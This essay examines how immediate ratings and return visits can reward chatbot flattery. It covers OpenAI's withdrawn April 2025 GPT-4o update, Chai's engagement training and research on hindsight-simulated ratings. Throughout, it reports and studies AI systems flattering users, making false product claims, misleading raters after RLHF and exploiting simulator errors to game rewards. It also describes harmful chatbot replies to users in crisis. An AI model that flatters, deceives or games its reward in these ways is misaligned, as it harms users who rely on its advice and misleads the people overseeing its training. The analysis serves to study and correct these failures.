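1. If honest mechanics always do the right repair, they replace half the engines they see, while the crook replaces all of them. Each new engine on the record therefore doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook. They start at 1 to 99, reach 64 to 99 after six engines in a row, and pass evens at the seventh, with 128 to 99.
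2. After the seventh engine, motorists stay away for good, because a mechanic without customers can't improve the record.
3. An honest mechanic who has replaced six engines in a row now meets a seventh car that needs one. Replacing the engine brings in 100 and ends the business. A tune-up loses 300, but it proves that the mechanic isn't the crook. If each visit counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the business this saves is worth 900, so the mechanic does the tune-up and comes out 600 ahead.
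4. The seventh motorist can work this out. After six engines, even an honest mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, so the motorist stays at home.
5. That makes the sixth engine the one that ends the business, and the mechanic has the same reason to avoid it. The reasoning repeats for the fifth engine, the fourth and so on, back to the first customer.

Here, the more the mechanic values later business, the more tempting it is to protect the record with a wrong repair, although caring about the future normally makes honesty more attractive. In the lecture notes *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) calls this sort of effort "pandering".

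Ely and colleagues show that letting motorists find out how earlier repairs turned out does not solve the problem unless the information is perfectly accurate. Forgetting older repairs doesn't help much either. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, if motorists see only a short stretch of the record, the mechanic has no reason to pander, but motorists can't learn anything useful from it.

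The collapse depends on strong assumptions. Motorists must be able to stay away, and there must not be too many mechanics who would do the right repair regardless of its effect on their reputation. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses can be avoided if customers, like the mechanic, have a long-term interest in the relationship. A regular customer therefore has an advantage over a stranger who reads reviews.

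There is little evidence that real markets collapse this way. Grosskopf and Sarin found hardly any sign of the effect in a laboratory test, but this may not settle the matter because, as Kerschbamer and Sutter point out, a computer played part of the market and information travelled unusually smoothly. Mimra and colleagues regard their results under price competition as the first evidence for bad reputation, but they attribute the extra cheating to falling prices, not to honest sellers trying to distinguish themselves from dishonest ones.

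### Rewarding the cheaper repair

Frankel and Schwarz (2009), in *Experts and Their Records*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, even though the customers in their model know just as little. The experts care nothing about customers and earn more from major treatments than from minor ones. Customers can see only which treatments each expert has provided, but they can still keep experts truthful by being more likely to choose one whose last treatment was minor.

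Suppose a tune-up earns the mechanic 60 and a new engine 100, and each visit again counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. After a tune-up, the next customer always chooses the same mechanic. After a new engine, the next customer does so with probability q, and otherwise the mechanic gets no more work. A mechanic who did only tune-ups would earn

60 + 0.9 × 60 + 0.9² × 60 + … = 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600

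Replacing an engine today earns 100 plus 0.9 × q × 600. The two choices are worth the same when q is about 0.93. The mechanic then gains nothing by lying in either direction and may as well do the repair the car needs.

The mechanic's choice is sensitive to how often customers return. If they returned only three times in four after a new engine, replacing one would be worth 505, and the mechanic would do tune-ups on cars that needed engines. Something similar happened in California, where drivers also favoured garages that had given them the cheaper result. Failing a car seems to have cost garages more in lost business than they earned from repairing it, and inspectors became too lenient.

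Customers would also have to know what mechanics earn from each repair. *Experts and Their Records* proves that experts whose profits are private can't always be truthful, though very patient ones can be truthful almost always. Even when profits are known, there is another equilibrium in which every expert always sells the major treatment. The hopeful result also assumes that customers can't leave the market, which rules out the collapse in Ely and Välimäki's model. It also requires customers to sometimes stop using a mechanic who replaced an engine that needed replacing.

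### Customers who were served well and customers who were pleased

Both a good repair and a pleasant experience can bring a customer back to a garage. If a customer returns because the car started every morning all winter, that return is evidence about the repair. A driver whose car passed its emissions test knew the result before leaving and learned nothing more about the inspection over the next two years. That driver's return gives the garage no more information than a five-star review on the day would have. The same may be true of people who return to a chatbot that flatters them.

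Garages that count returning customers can't separate these two groups. They would have to track what happened to the cars, for instance by recording how many came back with the same fault, and even that would miss unnecessary repairs. California had undercover officials take cars that were set up to fail to garages, and cited the inspectors who passed the cars. Garages still failed only about half as many cars as the state's own inspectors would have.

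## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: ratings, return visits and later complaints

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter people and agree with almost anything they said. The company had mistaken users' pleasure with the model for evidence that it served them well. It withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT's April 2025 update on thumbs-up ratings, and users turned out to like flattery. OpenAI also tracked whether people returned to each trial version, and they returned more often to the flattering one. People usually describe the update as a warning about the ratings alone.

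### How the thumbs outweighed the main reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted combination of rewards. According to OpenAI, the main reward had been limiting sycophancy. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and how recent its information was. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward's influence.

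Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs reward gives them 5 and 9. If the thumbs have weight w and the main reward has the rest, the honest answer leads by

(1 − w)·(8 − 6) − w·(9 − 5) = 2 − 6w

At w = 0.25, the honest answer leads by 0.5, so training still favours honesty. Now suppose another change narrows the main reward's gap between the two answers from 2 to 1. Without the thumbs ratings, the honest answer would still lead by 1. With them, its lead is 1 − 5w, or −0.25, so training favours flattery. Engineers who tested each change separately would have found that training still favoured honesty.

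Both rewards were immediate, since each scored a response before anyone had acted on it. The main reward was better at discouraging flattery, but not because it measured later consequences.

### HH wins the trials

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article reports that engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then compared versions on live users in A/B tests. The clear winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its responses, and four employees said that users were also more likely to return to it daily.

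Unlike the preferences, which were immediate ratings, return visits were a late signal. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had started tracking how often people used it in early 2023, over objections from colleagues who didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become important measures of success.

The warning came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Its members talked to HH and thought it felt off because its replies did too much to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says some expert testers found the model slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

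OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a sycophancy test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts this with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement". OpenAI released HH anyway because the users who had tried it liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

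| Signal | When it arrived | What it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | Right after a response | Flattery |
| Users' preferences in the A/B tests | Right after a response | HH |
| Return visits in the A/B tests | From the next day | HH |
| The tone team's opinion | Before release | Holding HH back |
| Public complaints | Within two days of release | Withdrawing HH |
| Reports of mental health crises | Over weeks and months | A less agreeable model |
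| Protests from attached users | August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o | The more agreeable model |
| Lawsuits | From August 2025 | Stronger safeguards |

The tone team was right about HH before the later signals against it arrived. The return rate was also a delayed signal, but it was misleading, so delay alone doesn't make a signal trustworthy. The team had no more information about consequences than the users did, but its members were judging the model against OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, and they weren't asking it about their own novels and business plans.

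The public complaints came late for OpenAI, but most of the people complaining hadn't waited to see how the advice turned out. They could see the flattery on the screen and, unlike the trial users, they could see each other's conversations. Someone told that their idea is brilliant may believe it, but probably won't after seeing fifty strangers get the same compliment.

### Would "long-term user satisfaction" have stopped HH?

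In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't define long-term satisfaction. If OpenAI had measured it by whether users came back daily, the case for approving HH would have been stronger under the new policy than under the old one.

If flattery brought HH's users back, then d was smaller than h in the earlier condition for honesty. But users may also have returned because HH was more useful, since the engineers had tried to make the new versions better at science and coding. Nobody has published how much more often HH's users came back, or for how long OpenAI followed them. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have had to train the same model with and without the thumbs reward, give each version to a different group of users, and compare the groups'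 return rates and the accuracy of the answers they got.

OpenAI defends its use of return visits in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company says it doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does count whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". A spokesperson gave the Times the same reason.

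This defence is reasonable for tasks whose results users can check, since someone whose spreadsheet formula fails will try another chatbot. It is much weaker for advice about a marriage or a medicine, because the user may never learn that the advice was bad. Such users may keep coming back, as Californian drivers did to the garages that had passed their cars.

Some of the people ChatGPT served worst were among its most frequent users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who became delusional while using it for many hours every day. Measured by return rate, each of them would count as a success. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 participants for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as much as a cause,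 but in either case frequent return was not a reliable sign that someone was doing well.

An average also hides rare harm. After August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 people among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, but only seven in a trial group of 10,000. If a sycophantic version doubled the number to 14, the difference could easily be due to chance. A trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to detect a doubling four times out of five. OpenAI had more than enough users for such a trial, but in April it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

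### Chai Research's companion chatbots

Another company, Chai Research, had already shown how to train a chatbot to bring people back. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging without paying anyone to rate responses.

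They used a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that had been further trained on novels and other literature. To make the replies more engaging, they added a small reward model, trained on the app's records of 50 million partial conversations, instead of adjusting GPT-J itself. For each message, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest.

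The researchers tried several definitions of a good reply, including that the user kept talking and that the user didn't press the button asking for a different reply. They gave each version of the chatbot to a separate group of new users and counted how many were active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The table compares each version with the same chatbot without a reward model.

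| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Return rate on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | 23.6% higher | 12.1% higher |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | 3.6% higher | 24.7% higher |
| Both | 16.8% higher | 30.3% higher |

The margins of error on the return rates are about 4.5 percentage points. The gains are relative, so a 30 per cent rise would turn a return rate of 10 per cent into 13 per cent.

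The reward that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar split among users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the longest conversations had fewer conversations, and the 10% who came back most often had shorter ones. This supports OpenAI's distinction between time spent and return visits, but doesn't show that either measures benefit to the user.

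Explicit ratings were a poor guide to engagement. Chai's users gave 84 per cent of rated messages the maximum four stars, which left little variation for training the reward model. When Irvine and colleagues trained it to predict a four-star rating, conversations grew by 1.2 per cent, which was within the margin of error. Training it to avoid one-star and two-star messages increased their length by 9.8 per cent, still far less than rewards based on what users did next. A company that wants engagement therefore has a reason to use behaviour instead of ratings.

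Irvine and colleagues did not study whether users were better off or whether the successful replies were more flattering. This matters less for an entertainment app, where return visits are a reasonable sign that users are satisfied. The method is riskier when people use the same kind of chatbot for medical or legal advice.

Even Chai used the thirty-day return rate only to choose between versions of its model. Its reward model predicted what users would do within a message or two. Irvine and colleagues explain that measuring retention is slow and expensive because a group of users has to stay with one version for the entire period. OpenAI also used return visits to compare finished versions of its model, but it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

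Using return rates only to choose among versions limits how much they can shape a model. Choosing the best of eight versions provides no more information than three yes-or-no answers, whereas training adjusts a model using scores on many thousands of responses. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore probably did much more than the return rate to make HH sycophantic, though the return rate helped HH pass the last check before release.

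### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version it had released in late March. Altman, the company's chief executive, had posted that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The complaints therefore led OpenAI to withdraw HH, whose flattery was ridiculous, but GG, whose flattery was milder, remained the default until August.

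Signs of more serious harm appeared before HH was released. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. The same month, Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and before his death in April it gave him instructions for a noose.

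The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises the chatbot caused, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. The transcripts are better evidence than the count because they show what the chatbot told people who were already in danger.

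In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford who tested it with the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Many users disliked the change, saying that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend. This feedback was also delayed and came from people who had used the product repeatedly, but it favoured the version that had done more harm. Doctors who stop prescribing needless antibiotics can face a similar reaction from patients who have come to expect them.

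OpenAI partly gave in. In October, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, with a choice of personalities. That month Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

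### Lawsuits by families and states

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death suits. Other claims have taken longer. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports that the parents of Bowen Wan sued in October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors. When they sued, GPT-4o had not been ChatGPT's default model for over a year.

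States have also sued, starting with Florida in June 2026. That month, 42 states subpoenaed the company. Harvey, in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, calls this the first major investigation into how a chatbot behaves rather than how it handles people's data. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar case from Texas.

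*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The complaints cite dangerous medical advice and failures to discourage suicide and violence. They also present sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent.

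None of these allegations has yet been tried in court. The Times's reporting supports part of the last one, since OpenAI chose a sycophantic version that raised the return rate, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted the sycophancy. The company's principles discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had no test for it.

Attribution works differently in these suits than in a malpractice claim. A family has to connect one death to particular responses, while a state suing under consumer protection law can combine many incidents and focus on what the company told the public. The sums can be large. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over child safety on its social networks.

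The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) objects that OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI could meet that objection by adding a disclaimer, without improving ChatGPT's answers. According to PPC Land, Florida also quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had become too agreeable. Lawyers at other AI companies may conclude that it is safer not to publish such explanations, which would make the next failure harder to understand.

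### From complaints to training

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good, and to giving more weight to the opinions of staff who try the model. Under these rules, the tone team's opinion could have stopped HH in April.

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI added that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measuring long-term usefulness, but it didn't describe either change. More than 90 doctors had helped write criteria for judging long conversations, and ChatGPT had begun suggesting breaks during long sessions. In its 2026 replies to the states, OpenAI has emphasised protections for young users. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI on age prediction and tools for parents, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)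 describes a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August.

None of these protections changes the value of a return visit to OpenAI. In a post about its business model, OpenAI reports record numbers of daily and weekly users as a sign of growth and describes its move into advertising. Advertising gives a company another reason to value return visits, just as charging per visit gives a doctor a reason to value them.

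Complaints and lawsuits reach OpenAI but don't enter the model's reward. After the complaints about HH, staff rewrote the system prompt and then replaced one version with another, but neither step changed the reward. OpenAI later revised its use of feedback, which may have changed it. The lawsuits have cost the company money and taken up its attention, and it has responded mostly by pointing to safeguards around the model. Nothing in its accounts indicates that a user's later injury has ever led to a low score for the response that contributed to it.

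A thumbs-up can go into the reward without anyone reading the conversation. With slower evidence, people have to work out what went wrong, and they have other goals to meet. In October 2025, OpenAI's staff faced both a lawsuit over Raine's death and a target for more daily users.

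## An experiment that delayed the rating until the outcome was known

Evidence that a chatbot's advice did harm can take months to appear. Liang and colleagues tried to avoid the wait with RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), in which a language model simulates what a user does with the advice and how it turns out. The rater sees this simulated outcome before scoring the advice. The researchers trained one version of each chatbot on ratings given before the outcome was shown and another on ratings given afterward, then had people use both.

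### Foresight value and hindsight value

Even raters who try to think ahead can only forecast the results of advice, and the advice can distort their forecast. Liang and colleagues separate the forecast from the outcome. Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, such as whether a particular television has 8K resolution. Let z be the user's state of mind, and U(s, z) the benefit the user can expect from then on, given the world and what a person in that state of mind will do. Then

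foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs, b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from a simulator's beliefs, P(s)

The state of mind z appears in both values because good advice should change what the user does, but in the foresight value it also shapes the beliefs. A chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value either by leading the user to a better choice or by making a bad choice look good. The second doesn't raise the hindsight value, as long as the chatbot's claims don't influence the simulator. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

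A customer who buys nothing has a utility of 0, and one who buys a product that fails their requirement has a utility of −1. For a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when $600 would have been enough gives 600/800, or 0.75.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television. An $800 model has 8K, while the listing for a $600 model doesn't mention resolution, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it has 8K too. If the chatbot explains this, the customer buys the $800 model. That scores 0.75 if the cheaper one had 8K after all and 1 if it didn't, for an average of

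0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.925

If the chatbot instead claims that the $600 model has 8K, a customer who believes it expects a score of 1. The true average is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

Foresight favours the false claim by 1 to 0.925. Hindsight favours the honest answer by 0.925 to −0.4.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the rater needs to see. Suppose that each step's benefit lies between r_min and r_max, and counts for γ times as much as the step before. Cutting the future off after N steps then changes the comparison between two responses by at most

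γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and benefits between −1 and 1, this limit is 18 when N is 0, as in ordinary RLHF. It falls to 6.3 when N is 10 and to 0.09 when N is 50. The proof assumes that the rater sees what would really happen in the N steps, so it covers simulations that stop early but not inaccurate ones.

### Televisions with hidden features

The main experiment used an invented online shop with ten kinds of product. Each customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The listing could confirm a feature, rule it out or leave it unspecified. The chatbot could read the listings, but the customer saw at most the prices. The customer had one absolute requirement, asked the chatbot about it, and then bought something or left.

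In one example, the customer wanted a television that could play 3D films. Two models, priced at $1,807 and $1,475, could do so, and the listing for a third, at $953, didn't specify whether it could. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that all three could, and the customer bought the cheapest. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that the cheapest model's 3D capability was unspecified and recommended the $1,475 one.

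Llama-3.1-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings, so no people took part in the training. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and judged which shop had served it better. Liang and colleagues trained two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 of these comparisons and used another 1,000 for validation.

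With immediate ratings, the simulated customer judged the service before finding out about the product. With "partial hindsight", it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement. With "oracle hindsight", it received full information about the outcome. Liang and colleagues tried these ratings with two training algorithms. PPO uses a separate reward model, as is usual in RLHF, while DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

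Under PPO with immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. Since no customer can score below −1, at least 71 per cent must have bought something that failed their requirement. Under DPO, average utility was higher, at −0.51. Partial hindsight raised it to 0.18 under both algorithms, which is a large improvement but still a poor result, since a customer who never bought anything would have scored 0. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern for chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

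### What 200 people thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. One had learned from immediate ratings and the other from partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

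| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The 0.05 difference in the first row is well within its margin of error of about 0.28. A company that compared these chatbots by users' immediate ratings, much as OpenAI compared versions of its April update, would have had no reason to choose the honest one.

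The study had 200 participants but only ten scenarios, with ten people per chatbot in each. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, so everyone who asked the same chatbot the same thing in a scenario got the same answer. The evidence is therefore closer to ten conversations per chatbot than to a hundred. The reported p-value for the second rating, 0.00000004, matches a test that treats all 200 people as independent. The hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios, so the direction of the result is probably right, but the size of the gap could be quite different for other products.

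The stakes were also low. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes, spent none of their own money and received no television. They gave the second rating just after learning whether the product met the requirement, the same fact the simulated customers had used in training. The ratings therefore show that the training achieved its aim, but not that a buyer would still be satisfied a year later. Participants also never dealt with the chatbot again, so the experiment tested a delayed rating but not a repeated relationship.

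Liang and colleagues checked separately whether their simulated customer behaved like a person. They showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people, and in all ten the majority preferred the same shop as the model. The model's purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. These results are reassuring, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate of agreement as low as about 70 per cent, and the majority's preference doesn't show how many people disagreed.

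### Tests that had nothing to do with shopping

Liang and colleagues also gave the shopping chatbots standard tests of truthfulness and privacy, without training them any further. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Test | Before training | After immediate ratings | After hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising made-up answers to questions | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Average accuracy on four kinds of task that tempt models to invent facts | 44% | 43% | 50% |
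| Refusing to reveal private email addresses | 62% | 58% | 71% |
| Changing answers to suit the user's stated preferences (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

It is encouraging that training on shopping carried over at all, and that hindsight ratings did better than immediate ones on every line of the table. But the gains were uneven. Recognising made-up answers is a yes-or-no test, so a score of 58 per cent is not far above guessing. The largest gain was in refusing to reveal email addresses, which suggests that the training may have made the model more cautious in general as well as more honest. Sycophancy, the reason OpenAI had to withdraw its April update, hardly changed.

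### Was it the delay or the information?

The listing already existed when the chatbot misdescribed the television, so a rater who could read it would have caught the false claim without seeing anyone buy the product. RLHS therefore changes both when the rater gives a score and what the rater knows, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. A useful third group would have rated the conversation immediately with the listing in front of them. For mistakes like this one, fact-checking might work as well as hindsight and cost less. Waiting for the outcome matters more when nobody can look up the answer, as with advice about whether to leave a job.

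*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already examined raters who can't check everything. People had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program it had written. After RLHF, they approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers and 14 points more of the programs, but the share that was correct barely changed. With one of the two reward models used for the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41 to 65 per cent.

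That study is now weaker evidence than it first seemed. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code cut the stories off so early that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent and the gaming disappeared. The gaming also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the gaming.

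Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human ratings. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't read everything either. Even so, the new results suggest that giving correct answers may be the easiest way to score well when both the model and the rater have the facts, unlike in the RLHS shop, where the customers had almost none.

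*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author as *RLHS*, looked more closely at what those chatbots had learned from the immediate ratings. It varied only the listing's information about one feature of the cheapest product. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9 per cent of cases where the listing didn't specify and 11.8 per cent where it ruled the feature out. After RLHF, these figures rose to 84.5 and 67.9 per cent.

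The chatbot had not simply lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the feature and took the probability it assigned to each answer as a measure of its belief. They then calculated an index of indifference to truth:

index = 1 − |correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims|

The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF, mainly because the model stopped reporting its beliefs.

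*Machine Bullshit* also gives a reason to judge replies by their outcomes rather than by fact-checking them. Some of the shop chatbot's most harmful replies were literally true but misleading, much as a financial adviser might praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Such replies were associated with a loss of 0.49 in customers' utility before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards. A rater who checked each sentence for accuracy might approve such a reply, but would probably mark it down after seeing the customer's disappointment.

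The study doesn't provide independent support for hindsight ratings, because it came from largely the same team, used the same shop and didn't test the chatbots trained on hindsight. Liang and colleagues presented *RLHS* at a major language-technology conference in July 2026, but nobody else seems to have published a replication of its main result. The immediate ratings in the experiment were also unusually easy to game, because the customers couldn't check anything and no other reward discouraged this. Commercial developers combine users' ratings with rewards for correctness and safety, so immediate ratings probably do less damage in their products.

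### What the simulated customer never finds out

Partial hindsight can miss losses that the customer doesn't notice. In one scenario, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 both had them, and a $584 model's listing didn't specify. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that the $950 model was the only suitable one. The customer bought it, found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain, despite paying $180 more than necessary. The utility measure does reflect the loss, because it scores the purchase at 770/950, or 0.81.

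Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, in which customers learn nothing about the products they didn't buy. Full information would expose the problem, but real customers rarely get that information. The study with 200 people had a similar gap, since participants who bought nothing learned nothing more. If a chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a suitable product, that person's second rating would not have reflected the mistake.

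A simulation can also leave out the harm. The shop simulation ended when the customer learned whether the product had the right feature, so it could not include a television that broke down two years later or a purchase the customer couldn't afford. Such omissions are riskier with medical advice. If someone asks how to stop taking a seizure drug, a simulator might predict that the side effects will fade but fail to predict a seizure. The rater would then see a happy patient and might approve dangerous advice more confidently than without a simulation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages.

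The simulated outcome also has to be one that matters to the user. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media audiences. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Customers buy after reading the advertisement but before using the product, so the seller learns from a sale how persuasive the advertisement was, but little about whether the customer benefited.

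### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting a prediction that its words can't influence. They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own model, which has 7 billion. Utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 that immediate ratings produced.

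But the chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, so training can reward it for steering people towards products that the simulator overrates. In the earlier example, let p be the probability that the simulator gives to the $600 television having 8K. Persuading the customer to buy it earns an average of 2p − 1, and honest advice earns 1 − 0.25p. The false claim wins when

2p − 1 > 1 − 0.25p, or p > 8/9

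The true probability was 30 per cent, so the simulator could overestimate it badly and training would still favour honesty. That may be why the smaller simulator did so little harm. If the simulator's estimate were above 89 per cent, however, training would reward the false claim, just as immediate ratings do.

A chatbot that can recommend many things has more chances to find such an error. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose results a simulator predicts too optimistically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the danger precisely. Let J(π) be the average reward that a way of behaving, π, earns in reality, and J′(π) what it earns in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two ways of behaving for which

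J(π₁) > J(π₂) but J′(π₂) > J′(π₁)

The simulator gives the higher score to the behaviour that is worse in reality. The paper proves that when the range of possible behaviour is wide enough, this is true of every simulator except those that rank all behaviour exactly as it ranks in reality and those that score all behaviour the same. The proof doesn't show how much worse the higher-scoring behaviour is, or whether training would produce it.

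The same paper shows that keeping the simulated future short enough can rule out serious reversals. This is in tension with the RLHS theorem, under which raters do better the further ahead they see. A longer simulation leaves out fewer consequences, but its errors have more time to build up.

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, measured such errors in another simulated shop, where AI agents searched for products and bought them. They replayed the agents' actions in a working version of the shop to see which purchases really met the customer's requirements. The simulator wrongly counted 37 of 1,024 attempts as successes after 30 rounds of training, and 131 after 75 rounds. The number of successes it wrongly counted as failures stayed between 8 and 12. The agents' real success rate also rose, but by much less than the number of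 false successes. This fits the idea that training was steering the agents towards actions that the simulator wrongly counted as successes.

After 120 rounds, an agent trained only in the simulator met every requirement in 51.5 per cent of test tasks, compared with 65.0 per cent for one trained in the working shop. This problem may affect advice less, because RLHS can keep the conversation out of the simulator, whereas these agents' actions fed directly into it. The errors can also differ in direction. In a set of simulated household tasks, Mao and colleagues found more false failures than false successes.

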